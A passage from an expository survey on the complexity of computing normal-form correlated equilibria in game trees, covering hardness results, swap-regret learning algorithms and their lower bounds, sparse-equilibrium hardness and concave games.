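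Their upper bound was EXPTIME, which left a gap above PSPACE. Florian Horn, one of the four, closed the gap in a 2026 preprint, *The threshold problem for NFCE in extensive-form games with chance is ExpTime-complete*. Cheval and colleagues describe his result as a strengthening of their own lower bound. Every problem solvable in exponential time therefore reduces to this one. Because EXPTIME is strictly larger than P, the threshold problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this holds without any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Horn's result also makes the reversal firmer because ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE, so finding the best Nash equilibrium could be as hard as finding the best NFCE only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

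The table lists the complexity of both tasks for game trees with perfect recall.

| Notion | Finding any | Threshold, two players, no chance moves | Threshold, two players, chance moves | Threshold, any number of players, chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-complete for two players, FixP-complete for more | NP-complete | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| NFCE | in PPAD | NP-hard, in EXPTIME | NP-hard, in EXPTIME | EXPTIME-complete |
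| EFCE, extensive-form coarse, normal-form coarse | in P | in P | NP-complete (in P if triangle-free) | NP-complete |
| Agent-form, agent-form coarse | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For NFCEs in games without chance moves, the problem is still known only to be NP-hard and in EXPTIME. In the first version of the 2025 paper, Cheval and colleagues claimed PSPACE-hardness for this case too, by generalising the gadget that von Stengel and Forges had used to avoid chance moves. They withdrew the claim in the July 2026 revision because the generalised gadget did not support it. They suggest looking first for two-player games without chance moves in which every optimal NFCE needs an exponentially long list.

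## 2023 and 2024: approximate equilibria from learning algorithms

A mediator who can't compute an exact NFCE may settle for an ε-NFCE. At the start of 2023, the known algorithms for general game trees took exponential time even for a fixed tolerance such as ε = 0.1. By the end of that year, two groups had independently found the first algorithms that take polynomial time for every fixed ε. Both algorithms simulate players who play the game many times and learn from their payoffs, then use the record of play as the mediator's lottery.

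### Regret and equilibrium

Suppose a player with N pure strategies plays T rounds of a game. (In this section, N counts strategies and not the length of the game's description.) In round t the player picks a distribution x_t over the strategies, and then learns r_t(s), the payoff that each strategy s would have earned against the other players' choices in that round. The player's average swap regret is the Φ-regret with every deviation rule φ allowed:

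max over φ of (1/T) Σ_t Σ_s x_t(s) · [r_t(φ(s)) − r_t(s)].

External regret uses the same formula but allows only rules that replace every strategy with a single fixed strategy. Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* (2007) illustrates the difference with an investor. External regret compares the investor's results with holding one stock throughout, while swap regret also compares them with changes such as buying Microsoft every time they bought IBM.

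A player can have no external regret and still have a lot of swap regret. Suppose a player uses A in half of the rounds and B in the other half. The payoffs of strategies A, B and C are 0.6, 0 and 1 in the rounds with A, and 0, 0.6 and 0 in the rounds with B. The player's average payoff is 0.6, while the best single strategy, C, would have averaged only 0.5. But replacing A with C and keeping B would have averaged 0.8, so the swap regret is 0.2.

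If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record of play is an ε-correlated equilibrium. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra discovered this link in the 1990s. As with Φ-regret, the mediator picks a past round at random and draws each player's strategy independently from the distribution that player used in that round. If the mediator picked round t and recommends s to a player, following a deviation rule φ changes that player's expected payoff by r_t(φ(s)) − r_t(s). The average of this change over the rounds and recommendations is the expression inside the maximum above, so for any player and any φ it is at most the player's swap regret, which is at most ε.

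For example, two drivers in Chicken who cycle through the three combinations without a crash have no swap regret, and their record of play is the lottery that gives each of them 5 on average. If the players have only low external regret, the same argument applies only to constant rules and yields a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The proof works for any number of strategies, so it also applies to game trees, where a strategy is a complete plan. The result is then an ε-NFCE. The number of rounds still matters, because a polynomial-time algorithm can simulate only polynomially many.

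### One learner for each strategy

External regret can be reduced in relatively few rounds. The standard method, multiplicative weights, plays each strategy with probability proportional to exp(η · its total payoff so far), where η is a small step size. After M rounds, the average external regret is at most 2√(ln N / M), where N is the number of strategies. For a player with 2^100 strategies, ln N is 69.3, so about 28,000 rounds bring the average external regret down to 0.1.

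Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any such method into one with low swap regret. They run N copies of it, one for each strategy, and the copy for strategy i has to work out what to play instead of i. In each round, copy i proposes a distribution q_i. As in the algorithm of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, the player uses the stationary distribution p of the Markov chain that these proposals define:

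p(j) = Σ_i p(i) · q_i(j) for every strategy j.

When the payoffs r arrive, copy i receives them multiplied by p(i).

For example, suppose the copy for A proposes A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, and the copy for B proposes A with 0.3 and B with 0.7. The stationary distribution is (3/4, 1/4). If A has payoff 0 and B has payoff 1, the copy for A receives 3/4 · 0.1 = 0.075 and the copy for B receives 1/4 · 0.7 = 0.175. Their total, 0.25, equals the player's expected payoff.

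The guarantee follows because this equality holds in every round. Copy i has low external regret, so it earns nearly as much as if it had always proposed φ(i), whatever φ(i) is. Summing over all copies shows that the player earns nearly as much as the rule φ would have earned, with a shortfall of at most the sum of the N external regrets.

The number of rounds grows with N because the N copies share the payoffs. The probabilities p(i) add up to 1, so over T rounds the copies together receive T rounds' worth of payoffs. If the player spreads probability evenly, each copy receives only T/N rounds' worth. Each needs about ln N/ε² rounds' worth to learn anything useful, so T must be about N ln N/ε². For 2^100 plans and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^34 rounds, and the player would also have to run 2^100 copies in each round.

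Blum and Mansour asked whether fewer than N rounds could be enough. They proved that the answer is no if the learner must commit to one concrete strategy in each round and the adversary who sets the payoffs can react to it. Their adversary gives any strategy the learner has already used a payoff of 0 from then on. Of the remaining strategies, some get 0 or 1 at random and others always get 1/2. A learner who repeats a strategy therefore earns nothing in that round. A learner who keeps switching to new strategies uses each one only once, so a deviation rule can replace each with one that did better in that round. With fewer than N/2 rounds, the expected swap regret is at least 1/8 per round.

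This left open the case in which the learner announces a distribution over strategies and the regret is averaged over that distribution. That case is enough for computing an equilibrium, because nobody has to draw a strategy until the mediator samples from the equilibrium.

### Learners on several time scales

*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) answered the question with almost the same algorithm. Both papers appeared at STOC 2024. The player runs a small number d of ordinary learners with low external regret, rather than one learner per strategy, and the learners differ only in speed.

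Choose a block length M and let the game last T = M^d rounds. Number the learners from 0 to d − 1.

1. Learner 0 updates its distribution after every round, and restarts from scratch after M rounds.
2. Learner h keeps the same distribution for M^h rounds. It then updates once, using the average payoffs of those rounds as if they were a single round. After M such updates, which take M^(h+1) rounds, it restarts.
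3. In every round, the player plays the plain average of the d current distributions.

With M = 10 and d = 3, the game has 1,000 rounds. The fastest learner changes its distribution every round and restarts every 10 rounds. The middle one changes its distribution every 10 rounds and restarts every 100, and the slowest changes its distribution every 100 rounds and never restarts.

To bound the swap regret, let S_h be the average payoff over the T rounds from playing the best single strategy in hindsight for each block of M^h rounds. Then S_0 is the average payoff from choosing the best strategy separately in every round, and S_d is the average payoff from the best single strategy for the whole game. Let R_h be the average payoff of learner h.

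In the M^(h+1) rounds between restarts, learner h does nearly as well as the best single strategy for those rounds. So R_h is at least S_(h+1) − δ, where δ is the external regret of an ordinary learner after M updates.

Now apply a deviation rule φ to the play of learner h. Within a block of M^h rounds, the learner's distribution does not change, so φ replaces it with another distribution that does not change either. That distribution earns at most what the best single strategy for the block earns. After the deviation, learner h's payoff is therefore at most S_h, and the gain from φ is at most

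S_h − R_h ≤ S_h − S_(h+1) + δ.

The player's swap regret is at most the average of these bounds over the d learners. Everything between the first and last term cancels:

(1/d) · [(S_0 − S_1) + (S_1 − S_2) + … + (S_(d−1) − S_d)] + δ = (S_0 − S_d)/d + δ ≤ 1/d + δ.

Suppose d = 3 and the values S_0 to S_3 are 0.9, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5. A deviation rule could gain up to 0.2 + δ against the fastest learner, 0.05 + δ against the middle one and 0.15 + δ against the slowest, or about 0.13 + δ on average. A rule can gain a lot against one learner only if the best strategy changes a lot from block to block at that learner's speed. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this can happen at only a few speeds, and with many learners those few add little to the average gain.

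The bound holds even if the deviation rule can replace strategies differently for each learner and each block. An actual deviation rule is more limited, because its replacement depends only on the recommended strategy and not on which learner or round that strategy came from.

The number of strategies N affects only δ, and only through ln N. Dagan and colleagues state the result for any learner with low external regret, so it applies even to some games with infinitely many strategies. From this they also proved that approximate correlated equilibria exist in classes of infinite games where their existence had been unknown.

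### How many rounds

To get a swap regret of ε, Peng and Rubinstein make each of the two terms equal to ε/2. They use 2/ε learners and blocks of length 16 ln N/ε², which gives

T = (16 ln N / ε²)^(2/ε) rounds.

Dagan and colleagues state their bound as (ln N/ε²)^(O(1/ε)), where O(1/ε) is some constant times 1/ε. The table applies these formulas to a player with 100 binary information sets, so N = 2^100. The second row omits the factor 16 and the 2 in the exponent, and the last row omits the constants from Blum and Mansour's bound.

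| Rounds for N = 2^100 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several time scales, with constants | 4 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^100 |
| Several time scales, (ln N/ε²)^(1/ε) | 77,000 | 3 × 10^38 |
| One learner per strategy, N ln N/ε² | 4 × 10^32 | 9 × 10^33 |

At ε = 0.5 the new algorithm is faster by many orders of magnitude. At ε = 0.1 it is slower than the old one on a tree of this size, even ignoring the constants. Dagan and colleagues note that their bound is better only when ε is well above ln ln N/ln N, which is about 0.06 here. At ε = 0.1 the new algorithm becomes faster on larger trees. With 200 information sets, the second row grows by a factor of 2^10, to 3 × 10^41, while the last row grows by a factor of more than 10^30, to 2 × 10^64.

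None of these numbers corresponds to a practical algorithm, and the one that looks best is the least impressive, because two players can reach a tolerance of 0.5 without any learning. Let i be any plan for player 1, j a best reply of player 2 to i, and k a best reply of player 1 to j. Player 2 plays j, and player 1 tosses a coin between i and k. Each player can improve in at most half of the cases, by at most 1, so neither can gain more than 0.5. The 2023 algorithms are an advance because they work for any constant ε, however small, and for large numbers of players.

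Peng and Rubinstein's algorithm also works on ordinary payoff tables. For two players with N strategies each, it finds an ε-correlated equilibrium by looking up about N · (log N)^(O(1/ε)) of the 2N² payoffs, while finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require looking up nearly N². If each player knows only their own payoffs, the players can find an ε-correlated equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in log N.

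### Running the learners on a tree

A player in a tree-form game can't store a separate weight for each of 2^100 plans, so the d learners need a compact way to represent the weights. Peng and Rubinstein use multiplicative weights, where a plan's weight depends on the exponential of its total payoff. That payoff is a sum over separate parts of the tree, so the weight is a product with one factor for each part.

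In the hundred-card game, let B be player 1's total payoff so far from betting on a given card, and C the total from checking it, both multiplied by the card's probability of 1/100. Multiplicative weights over all 2^100 plans is the same as betting on each card independently with probability exp(ηB)/(exp(ηB) + exp(ηC)), so the learner needs only two totals per card. In a deeper tree, the learner works from the bottom up, adding the weights of the actions at each information set and multiplying the weights of the parts of the tree that an action leads to. It then draws a plan from the top down.

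Dagan and colleagues use a learner that works directly with path probabilities and randomises separately at each information set. The player picks one of the d learners at random and uses its strategy. Merging the learners into a single list of average path probabilities would change the distribution over plans, and the bound on swap regret would no longer apply. The other players' learners can use the averages, because their payoffs depend only on the path probabilities.

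The output is a mixture of T independent combinations of strategies, one per round. For a fixed number of players, Koller and Megiddo's conversion can also turn this output into an explicit list of polynomially many profiles.

### What the approximation scheme leaves out

For a tree with n binary information sets per player, ln N is about 0.7n, so the number of rounds is polynomial in n for every fixed ε. Each round takes polynomial time. The algorithm is therefore a PTAS, the first for NFCE in game trees. Peng and Rubinstein note that researchers had often conjectured the problem to be intractable. Zhang and colleagues give the running time as the size of the game raised to a power of roughly 1/ε.

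Since ε is in the exponent, halving it more than squares the number of rounds, and an exact equilibrium would take infinitely many. The regret after T rounds falls only like 1/log T, and Anagnostides and colleagues call such algorithms "weakly sublinear". The algorithm is useless if the error has to shrink as the game grows. With 100 information sets and ε = 1/100, the formula gives about 10^584 rounds even without its constants, while the whole payoff table of a two-player game of this kind has only about 10^60 cells.

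A constant ε also allows bad advice in rare situations. Each card in the hundred-card game comes up once in a hundred deals, so a player who disobeys only when holding card 37 gains at most 0.01 on average, however bad the advice. With ε = 0.1, the mediator's advice could be as bad as possible for ten of the cards.

This problem has a remedy in Bayesian games, where each player privately learns a type, such as a card, and then all players move once at the same time. The hundred-card game is equivalent to a Bayesian game, because player 2 can decide in advance whether to call a bet. Peng and Rubinstein run a separate multiplicative-weights learner for each type inside the multi-scale algorithm in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*. Chance determines how often each type occurs, so each type's learner keeps its regret low whatever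 the player does with the other types. The algorithm takes (log m/ε²)^(O(1/ε)) rounds for m actions per type, regardless of the number of types.

For the hundred-card game at ε = 0.1, this lowers the count, ignoring constants, from 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^18. The tolerance now also holds for each card separately. The trick fails in general trees, where a player's own earlier moves determine how often the game reaches an information set. The same paper proves, under an assumption about PPAD, that if the learners run in polynomial time, the number of rounds in trees must grow almost polynomially with the number of information sets.

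### Lower bounds for tables

Both 2023 groups also proved that no learner can do much better against an adversary who chooses the payoffs. Peng and Rubinstein showed that the average swap regret after T rounds is at least on the order of 1/log T, until T gets close to N. To bring it down to ε, a learner therefore needs a number of rounds that is either exponential in 1/ε or close to N/ε². This holds even if the adversary fixes all the payoffs in advance. Dagan and colleagues proved a similar bound, with an exponent of ε^(−1/6) for an adversary who fixes the payoffs in advance and ε^(−1/3) for one who reacts to the learner.

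Dagan and colleagues arrange the T rounds as the leaves of a binary tree, from left to right, and assign two strategies to each node. The tree only organises the payoffs and is not a game tree. In each round, the adversary picks a random node on the path from the root to that round's leaf, with deeper nodes slightly more likely. It gives a payoff of 1 to one of that node's two strategies and 0 to all other strategies.

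A learner who plays a strategy high up in the tree would have earned slightly more at that moment from a strategy one step further down the path. If the learner instead plays the strategies at the leaves, it profits from each one in only one round, and a deviation rule can replace it with whichever strategy did best in that round.

A node stays on the path for twice as long as its left child. A learner who kept playing the node's strategy after the left child dropped out would make up for the earlier loss, because one deviation rule has to cover all the rounds in which the learner played that strategy. To prevent this, the adversary tosses a coin halfway through the node's rounds and, on heads, moves the node's payoffs to its second strategy. The learner can't predict the toss. With probability 1/4, the node's first strategy stops yielding a payoff then, while the left child's strategy has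 yielded slightly more all along, and the deviation rule gains the difference.

These lower bounds nearly match the algorithms' upper bounds. In both, the number of rounds is exponential in a power of 1/ε until the method with one learner per strategy needs fewer rounds. They still differ in their dependence on N, because the exponential has base ln N in the upper bound but does not depend on N in the lower bound.

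The bounds imply little about game trees, because they rely on an adversary that can reward one strategy and give nothing to the others. In the hundred-card game, two plans that differ on a single card differ in payoff by at most 0.01, so an adversary can't give 1 to one and 0 to the other. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that a much faster learner for trees was therefore still possible, then proves that the number of rounds must be exponential there too.

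## 2023 to 2026: lower bounds on learning in game trees

The multi-scale learners of 2023 bring swap regret below any fixed ε in polynomially many rounds, but an FPTAS based on learning would need a faster learner. Let d be the number of leaves in a player's own decision tree, which branches at the player's choices and at what the player then observes. If a learner's average swap regret after T rounds were at most a polynomial in d divided by a fixed power of T, such as √T, the players could reach error ε in a number of rounds polynomial in d and 1/ε. A mediator could then use their record of play as an ε-NFCE. Anagnostides and colleagues prove in their November 2026 paper that no learner achieves such a regret bound for every tree. The theorem first circulated in the short manuscript *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*.

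For certain arbitrarily large trees and any ε, there is an adversary against which a learner's expected swap regret is at least ε if it plays at most

exp(c · min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

rounds, where c is a positive constant. At ε = d^(−3/7) the two terms are equal, so the learner needs a number of rounds exponential in d^(1/14). Unlimited computing power doesn't help, and the adversary doesn't even have to react, because it draws all its payoffs before the first round. For a fixed ε the bound is only a constant, so it does not conflict with the PTAS.

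### Random targets

In the lower bound for tables, the adversary rewards one strategy at a time. It can't do this in a tree, because payoffs are linear in the path probabilities, so similar plans earn similar amounts. The new proof avoids this problem by making the plans that matter very dissimilar.

The learner picks one of k poker tables, receives one of n cards, and then bets or checks. A plan consists of a table and a choice to bet or check for each card. Before play begins, the adversary prepares a large number N of target plans, assigning each one to a table and tossing a coin to set its choice for each card. In every round it selects one target. The learner gets 0 if its table differs from the target's, and otherwise gets the fraction of cards on which the two plans agree minus the fraction on which they differ. This payoff is a sum over cards, so it is linear.

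The target earns 1, while an unrelated plan agrees with it on about half the cards and earns about 0. With n = 10,000 cards, the probability that two random plans score above 0.1 or below −0.1 against each other is at most 2e^(−50). The adversary can therefore draw a billion random targets and be more than 99.9% sure that no two score outside that range against each other. The number of nearly unrelated targets can grow exponentially with n.

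The order of the targets comes from the binary tree of rounds that Dagan and colleagues used for payoff tables. All the targets from one level of that tree go to the same poker table, so k is about log T. As the rounds pass, the path to the current leaf moves from left to right at every level, so the adversary works through the targets at each poker table in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one.

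The key step turns any learner for the tree into a learner for the original table game that does about as well. A plan in the tree can copy one target on half of the cards and a later target on the other half, scoring about 0.5 against both, which no single strategy in the table game could do. But the adversary chose the later target at random, so the learner could not have prepared this plan before that target appeared. Once it has appeared, the earlier target may never score again. So only the last target that the plan resembles matters, and the table learner can imitate the plan by playing that target's strategy with probability 0.5 and otherwise playing a strategy that always scores zero.

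Profitable deviations carry over from the table game to the tree. If a rule in the table game replaces one strategy with another, the matching rule in the tree replaces the plan with the other strategy's target and earns the same up to a small error. The tree learner's swap regret is therefore almost as large as the table learner's, which is at least a constant times 1/k⁶ by the earlier theorem.

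The exponent 1/14 follows from this construction. The errors have to be smaller than 1/k⁶, so the adversary needs about k¹² · log N cards to keep N targets apart. Since k is about log N, the k poker tables with their cards give about (log N)¹⁴ leaves. The resulting exponential growth is so slow that, with constants set to 1, exp(d^(1/14)) overtakes d² only when d reaches about 10³⁰. The theorem concerns arbitrarily large trees, so it rules out obtaining an FPTAS from a learner that handles any payoffs, but it implies almost nothing about trees small enough to store.

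### Calibrated forecasts

The theorem also limits how quickly a forecaster can become calibrated in high dimensions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. In high-dimensional calibration, each forecast is a list of d numbers, and the average outcome over the occasions on which a given list was forecast must be close to that list. Suppose a player in a tree asks such a forecaster for the payoffs at the d leaves and plays the plan that is best under the forecast. Over the rounds in which the player used a given plan, the average payoffs are close to the average forecast, and the plan was the best reply to each forecast. No other plan would have done noticeably better in those rounds, so the player has low swap regret. A forecaster that became calibrated quickly would thus yield a learner that the theorem rules out. Anagnostides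 and colleagues report that Fishelson, Golowich, Mohri and Schneider used this argument, which goes back to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, to prove an exponential lower bound for high-dimensional calibration. Binghui Peng's earlier bound was only quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that was a power of log d.

### Learners who face each other

Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that independent learning "inherently fails to converge to correlated equilibria in polynomial time." Their theorem proves less, because it concerns one learner facing payoffs chosen by an adversary. In a game, the payoffs come from other players who are also learning, which can make the problem much easier. Against an adversary, a player's total external regret after T rounds grows like √T. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich showed in 2021 that each player's regret grows only polylogarithmically in T if all the players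 of a table game use a version of multiplicative weights that counts the latest round twice. The theorem does not rule out a similar improvement for swap regret in trees.

A mediator also doesn't have to use learning. Even if player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game has the decision tree from the proof, a linear program finds an equilibrium quickly. The ellipsoid algorithms for Φ-equilibria reach exponential precision, while a simulation whose error shrinks like 1/√T would need exponentially many rounds to do so.

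Another group of results applies to learners who face each other, but most need an unproved assumption. When the players choose their mixed strategies independently in every round, the record of play over T rounds is a mixture of T product distributions. If T = 1 and this mixture is an equilibrium, it is a Nash equilibrium. If no efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium that mixes only T product distributions, no efficient learners can reach one in T rounds. This holds even if they know the whole game, take turns updating their strategies, or follow a common plan. Most of these papers call such equilibria sparse, but Peng and Rubinstein prefer "low rank" because each product distribution may have a very large support.

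### How the mediator's secret leaks

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) introduced the method. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, moves from state to state depending on what the players do. Foster and colleagues take a two-player normal-form game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find and have the players repeat it H times, seeing each other's moves after each repetition. The problem is to find a coarse correlated equilibrium of the repeated game that mixes T product distributions.

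The mediator's only secret is which of the T distributions it is using, and the players' moves reveal it. Suppose a repeated game of Chicken has two equally likely distributions, and Column yields with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. If Column yields in five of six rounds, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the first. A player who ignores the mediator can do this calculation for all T candidates after every round and use the result to predict the others' next moves. This method, due to Vladimir Vovk, has an average prediction error of at most √(ln T/H) over H repetitions. With a million candidates, about 1,400 repetitions are enough to keep the average error within 0.1.

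Once the secret is revealed, the players are in effect choosing independently. If their strategies were never close to a Nash equilibrium of the table game, one of them could predict the others, play a best reply and gain. An equilibrium of the repeated game must therefore contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table game somewhere, which an algorithm can find by searching.

In a repeated game, the players can deter a deviation by threatening to punish it later. To close this loophole, Foster and colleagues add a third player, the Kibitzer, which they take from a 2008 paper by Christian Borgs and colleagues. The name comes from the Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. In every repetition, the Kibitzer names one of the two original players and an alternative move. The Kibitzer receives what that player would have gained by making that move, the named player loses the same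 amount, and the other player gets 0. If both drivers in Chicken yield and the Kibitzer has named Row and "dare", the Kibitzer gets 7 − 6 = 1 and Row gets −1.

Punishment no longer works, because a player who makes a best reply to the opponent can't lose to any alternative that the Kibitzer names. Each original player can therefore secure about 0 in every repetition, whatever the others do. The payoffs add up to 0, so the Kibitzer can't earn much more than 0 in equilibrium. But the Kibitzer could earn more if one of the two original players always had a profitable alternative to their strategy.

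For three players with arbitrary strategies, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a coarse equilibrium that mixes polynomially many product distributions, to inverse-polynomial accuracy, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD. If each player's move may depend only on the current state, the same hardness holds for two players, assuming only that PPAD differs from P. When the players have to discover the rules by playing, Foster and colleagues prove without any complexity assumption that the number of queries about the game must grow exponentially with the number of players.

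These results limit the form of the output. The V-learning algorithm finds a coarse equilibrium of any Markov game in polynomial time if the players share random bits, but that equilibrium may be a mixture of exponentially many product distributions.

### From Markov games to trees

The description of a Markov game barely grows when the players repeat a table game, because the state can omit most of the past, but a game tree has to list every history. If the table game has m moves per player, the Kibitzer has 2m options, so each repetition multiplies the number of positions by 2m³. With m = 10, three repetitions produce 8 billion positions. The number of repetitions must stay small, so the accuracy ε has to be a constant.

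Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023) quantified how much of the hardness remains in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds*. Let S be the number of positions, and suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could always find a coarse equilibrium that mixes 2^((log S)^γ) product distributions. The reduction requires the number of repetitions, H, to be at least about (log S)^γ. Since log S is about H · log m, an H of roughly (log m)^(γ/(1−γ)) is enough. The reduction then finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table game in time m^O(H).

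Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found an algorithm in 2003 that does this in time of about m^(log m). The new procedure would be faster if γ were below 1/2. But Aviad Rubinstein had shown that no algorithm is substantially faster than the 2003 one under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, which assumes that the end-of-a-line problem on strings of m bits takes time exponential in m, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under this hypothesis, efficient learners in a three-player tree therefore need at least 2^((log S)^(1/2−o(1))) rounds to reach a certain constant error, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as S grows. The argument fails at γ = 1/2 because the procedure is then no faster than the known algorithm.

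Multiplicative weights on a table of m plans can run efficiently on the underlying tree, so the same hypothesis also implies that it needs at least 2^((log log m)^(1/2−o(1))) rounds in some table games. About log m rounds are enough.

Peng and Rubinstein raised the exponent for trees from 1/2 to almost 1 in their paper on games with incomplete information. They start from a two-player Bayesian game instead of a table game, and look for independent strategies under which no type of either player can gain more than a constant ε by deviating. This problem is PPAD-complete even with two actions per type, so it should have no counterpart to the 2003 algorithm. Their Kibitzer names a player, one of that player's types and an alternative action, and chance then draws the other player's type. The Kibitzer has to choose the type because a strategy could be bad for only one type in a thousand, and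 random draws would rarely expose it.

The same calculation as before gives H = (log n)⁹ repetitions for γ = 0.9, where n is the number of types, so the tree has quasi-polynomial size. Peng and Rubinstein therefore only need to assume that some problem in PPAD has no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, which is weaker than the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

| Games | Players | Error | Product distributions needed | Assumption |
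|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, moves depend only on the state (2023) | 2 | inverse-polynomial | more than polynomially many | PPAD ≠ P |
| Markov, any strategies (2023) | 3 | inverse-polynomial | more than polynomially many | PPAD not in randomised polynomial time |
| Trees (2023) | 3 | constant | 2^((log S)^(1/2−o(1))) | exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD |
| Trees (2024) | 3 | constant | 2^((log S)^(1−o(1))) | PPAD not in quasi-polynomial time |

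All four bounds hold for coarse equilibria, and therefore for NFCEs, since every NFCE is a coarse equilibrium. The last bound is nearly tight for coarse equilibria in game trees, because multiplicative weights reaches a constant error in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of information sets.

The bounds for trees do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of equilibrium. They are consistent with a learner that takes S or S² rounds, and the ellipsoid method finds exact coarse equilibria of trees in polynomial time. The bounds also do not cover two-player trees. Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games in 2003, so repeating a hard two-player game without a Kibitzer would not produce a hard tree.

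There is some evidence of the same difficulty in ordinary games given as payoff tables. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) extends lower bounds for sum-of-squares algorithms, a broad family based on semidefinite programming, from Nash equilibria to mixtures of a few product distributions. The existing hardness proofs for Nash equilibria do not carry over easily even to mixtures of two, because they rely on the players' independence.

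### Bayesian games

A Bayesian game has a single round of simultaneous moves, so a player has no history from which to infer the mediator's choice. Learning is faster there, since the number of rounds that Peng and Rubinstein's algorithm needs does not depend on the number of types. In trees, under their assumption, the number of rounds must grow with the size of the tree even for coarse equilibria. The work per round in a Bayesian game grows in proportion to the number of types, up to a logarithmic factor. Each player estimates the payoffs by sampling the others' plans instead of summing over all of them.

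In a Bayesian game, a player's plan can still reveal information about the mediator's secret. Peng and Rubinstein give an example that works with a hundred cards. The mediator tosses a coin to choose player 2's move, 0 or 1. If the move is 0, player 1's plan is "B on every card" with probability 2/3 and "A on every card" with probability 1/3. If the move is 1, these probabilities are reversed. Player 1's payoff from A or B is always 0. Action C gives player 1 a payoff of 1 against 0 and −2 against 1, and action D gives −2 against 0 and 1 against 1. After hearing "B on every card", player 1 believes that player 2's move is 0 with probability 2/3, so the expected payoff is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 from C and −1 from D. The case of "A on every card" is symmetric, so player 1 has no reason to disobey.

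If the mediator instead draws the recommendation for each card separately, with the same probabilities, player 1's path probabilities are unchanged, but the plan contains about 67 Bs after a 0 and about 33 after a 1. By counting them, player 1 can predict player 2's move almost perfectly and earn nearly 1 by choosing C or D. A learner aiming for an NFCE must therefore track how its choices for different cards are correlated, whereas for coarse equilibria the path probabilities are enough.

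The Bayesian algorithm still takes a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε, so it is not an FPTAS either. The exponential lower bound on swap regret does not directly apply to Bayesian games, because its decision tree starts with the learner choosing a poker table, and the proof uses that choice to separate the groups of targets.

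## May to November 2026: hardness in games with polytope strategy sets

The lower bounds for learners don't apply to algorithms that read a game's description and compute an equilibrium in some other way. Ruling out every such algorithm requires a reduction from a hard problem, and before 2026 the convexity of the set of correlated equilibria was an obstacle to finding one.

PPAD-hardness proofs usually encode fixed points. Let f(x) = 4x − 3/2 on the interval from 0 to 1, with values clipped to that interval. The fixed points of f are 0, 1/2 and 1, and one can easily design a game with one Nash equilibrium for each of them. But a mediator may mix the equilibria for 0 and 1/2. Their average is 1/4, which is not a fixed point because f(1/4) = 0. An algorithm could still find 0 and 1/2 among the points being mixed, but other correlated equilibria of the same game mix only points that are not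 fixed points.

A problem with only one solution avoids this difficulty, because a single point is a convex set. In May 2026, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues used such a problem in *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* to give the first strong evidence that correlated equilibria are hard to compute in some games.

### Concave games and the imitation game

Their result concerns concave games, which J. B. Rosen introduced in 1965. Each player picks a point from a closed and bounded convex set, and each payoff is concave in the player's own point. This means that if the other players' choices are fixed, a player's payoff at the midpoint of two strategies is at least the average of the payoffs at those strategies. Polytope games are the special case in which the sets are polytopes and the payoffs are linear. When payoffs are nonlinear, a player may strictly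 prefer the midpoint to a coin toss between the two strategies, so a mediator can no longer replace a recommended interior point with a lottery over corners.

Rosen proved that every concave game has a Nash equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so finding a correlated equilibrium is no harder than PPAD, as long as the output is in a form a computer can check.

The reduction uses a two-player game that theorists call the imitation game. Both players choose points in the cube [0,1]^d, and f is a map from the cube to itself. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, with payoffs

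u₁ = −‖x − y‖² and u₂ = −‖y − f(x)‖².

The distance is the root mean square of the differences over the d coordinates, so opposite corners of the cube are at distance 1. Player 1 wants to match y, and player 2 wants to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f.

With a mediator, each player guesses a target that may vary, and the best guess under a squared penalty is the target's average. Therefore, in a correlated equilibrium, each x recommended to player 1 equals the average of y given x, and each y equals the average of f(x) given y. So every recommended x is a weighted average of the images f(x′) of recommended points x′.

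For the map f(x) = 4x − 3/2 with the cut-offs, the mediator can use this lottery:

| | y = 1/4 | y = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 3/8** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **x = 5/8** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If player 1 hears 3/8, then y is 1/4 with probability 3/4 and 3/4 with probability 1/4, so y averages 3/8. If player 2 hears 1/4, then x is 3/8 with probability 3/4 and 5/8 with probability 1/4. Since f(3/8) = 0 and f(5/8) = 1, the target f(x) averages 1/4. The other two recommendations are symmetric, so neither player gains by disobeying. But the mediator never recommends 0, 1/2 or 1 to player 1. It recommends only 3/8 and 5/8, and f moves each of them by 3/8.

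### Contractions

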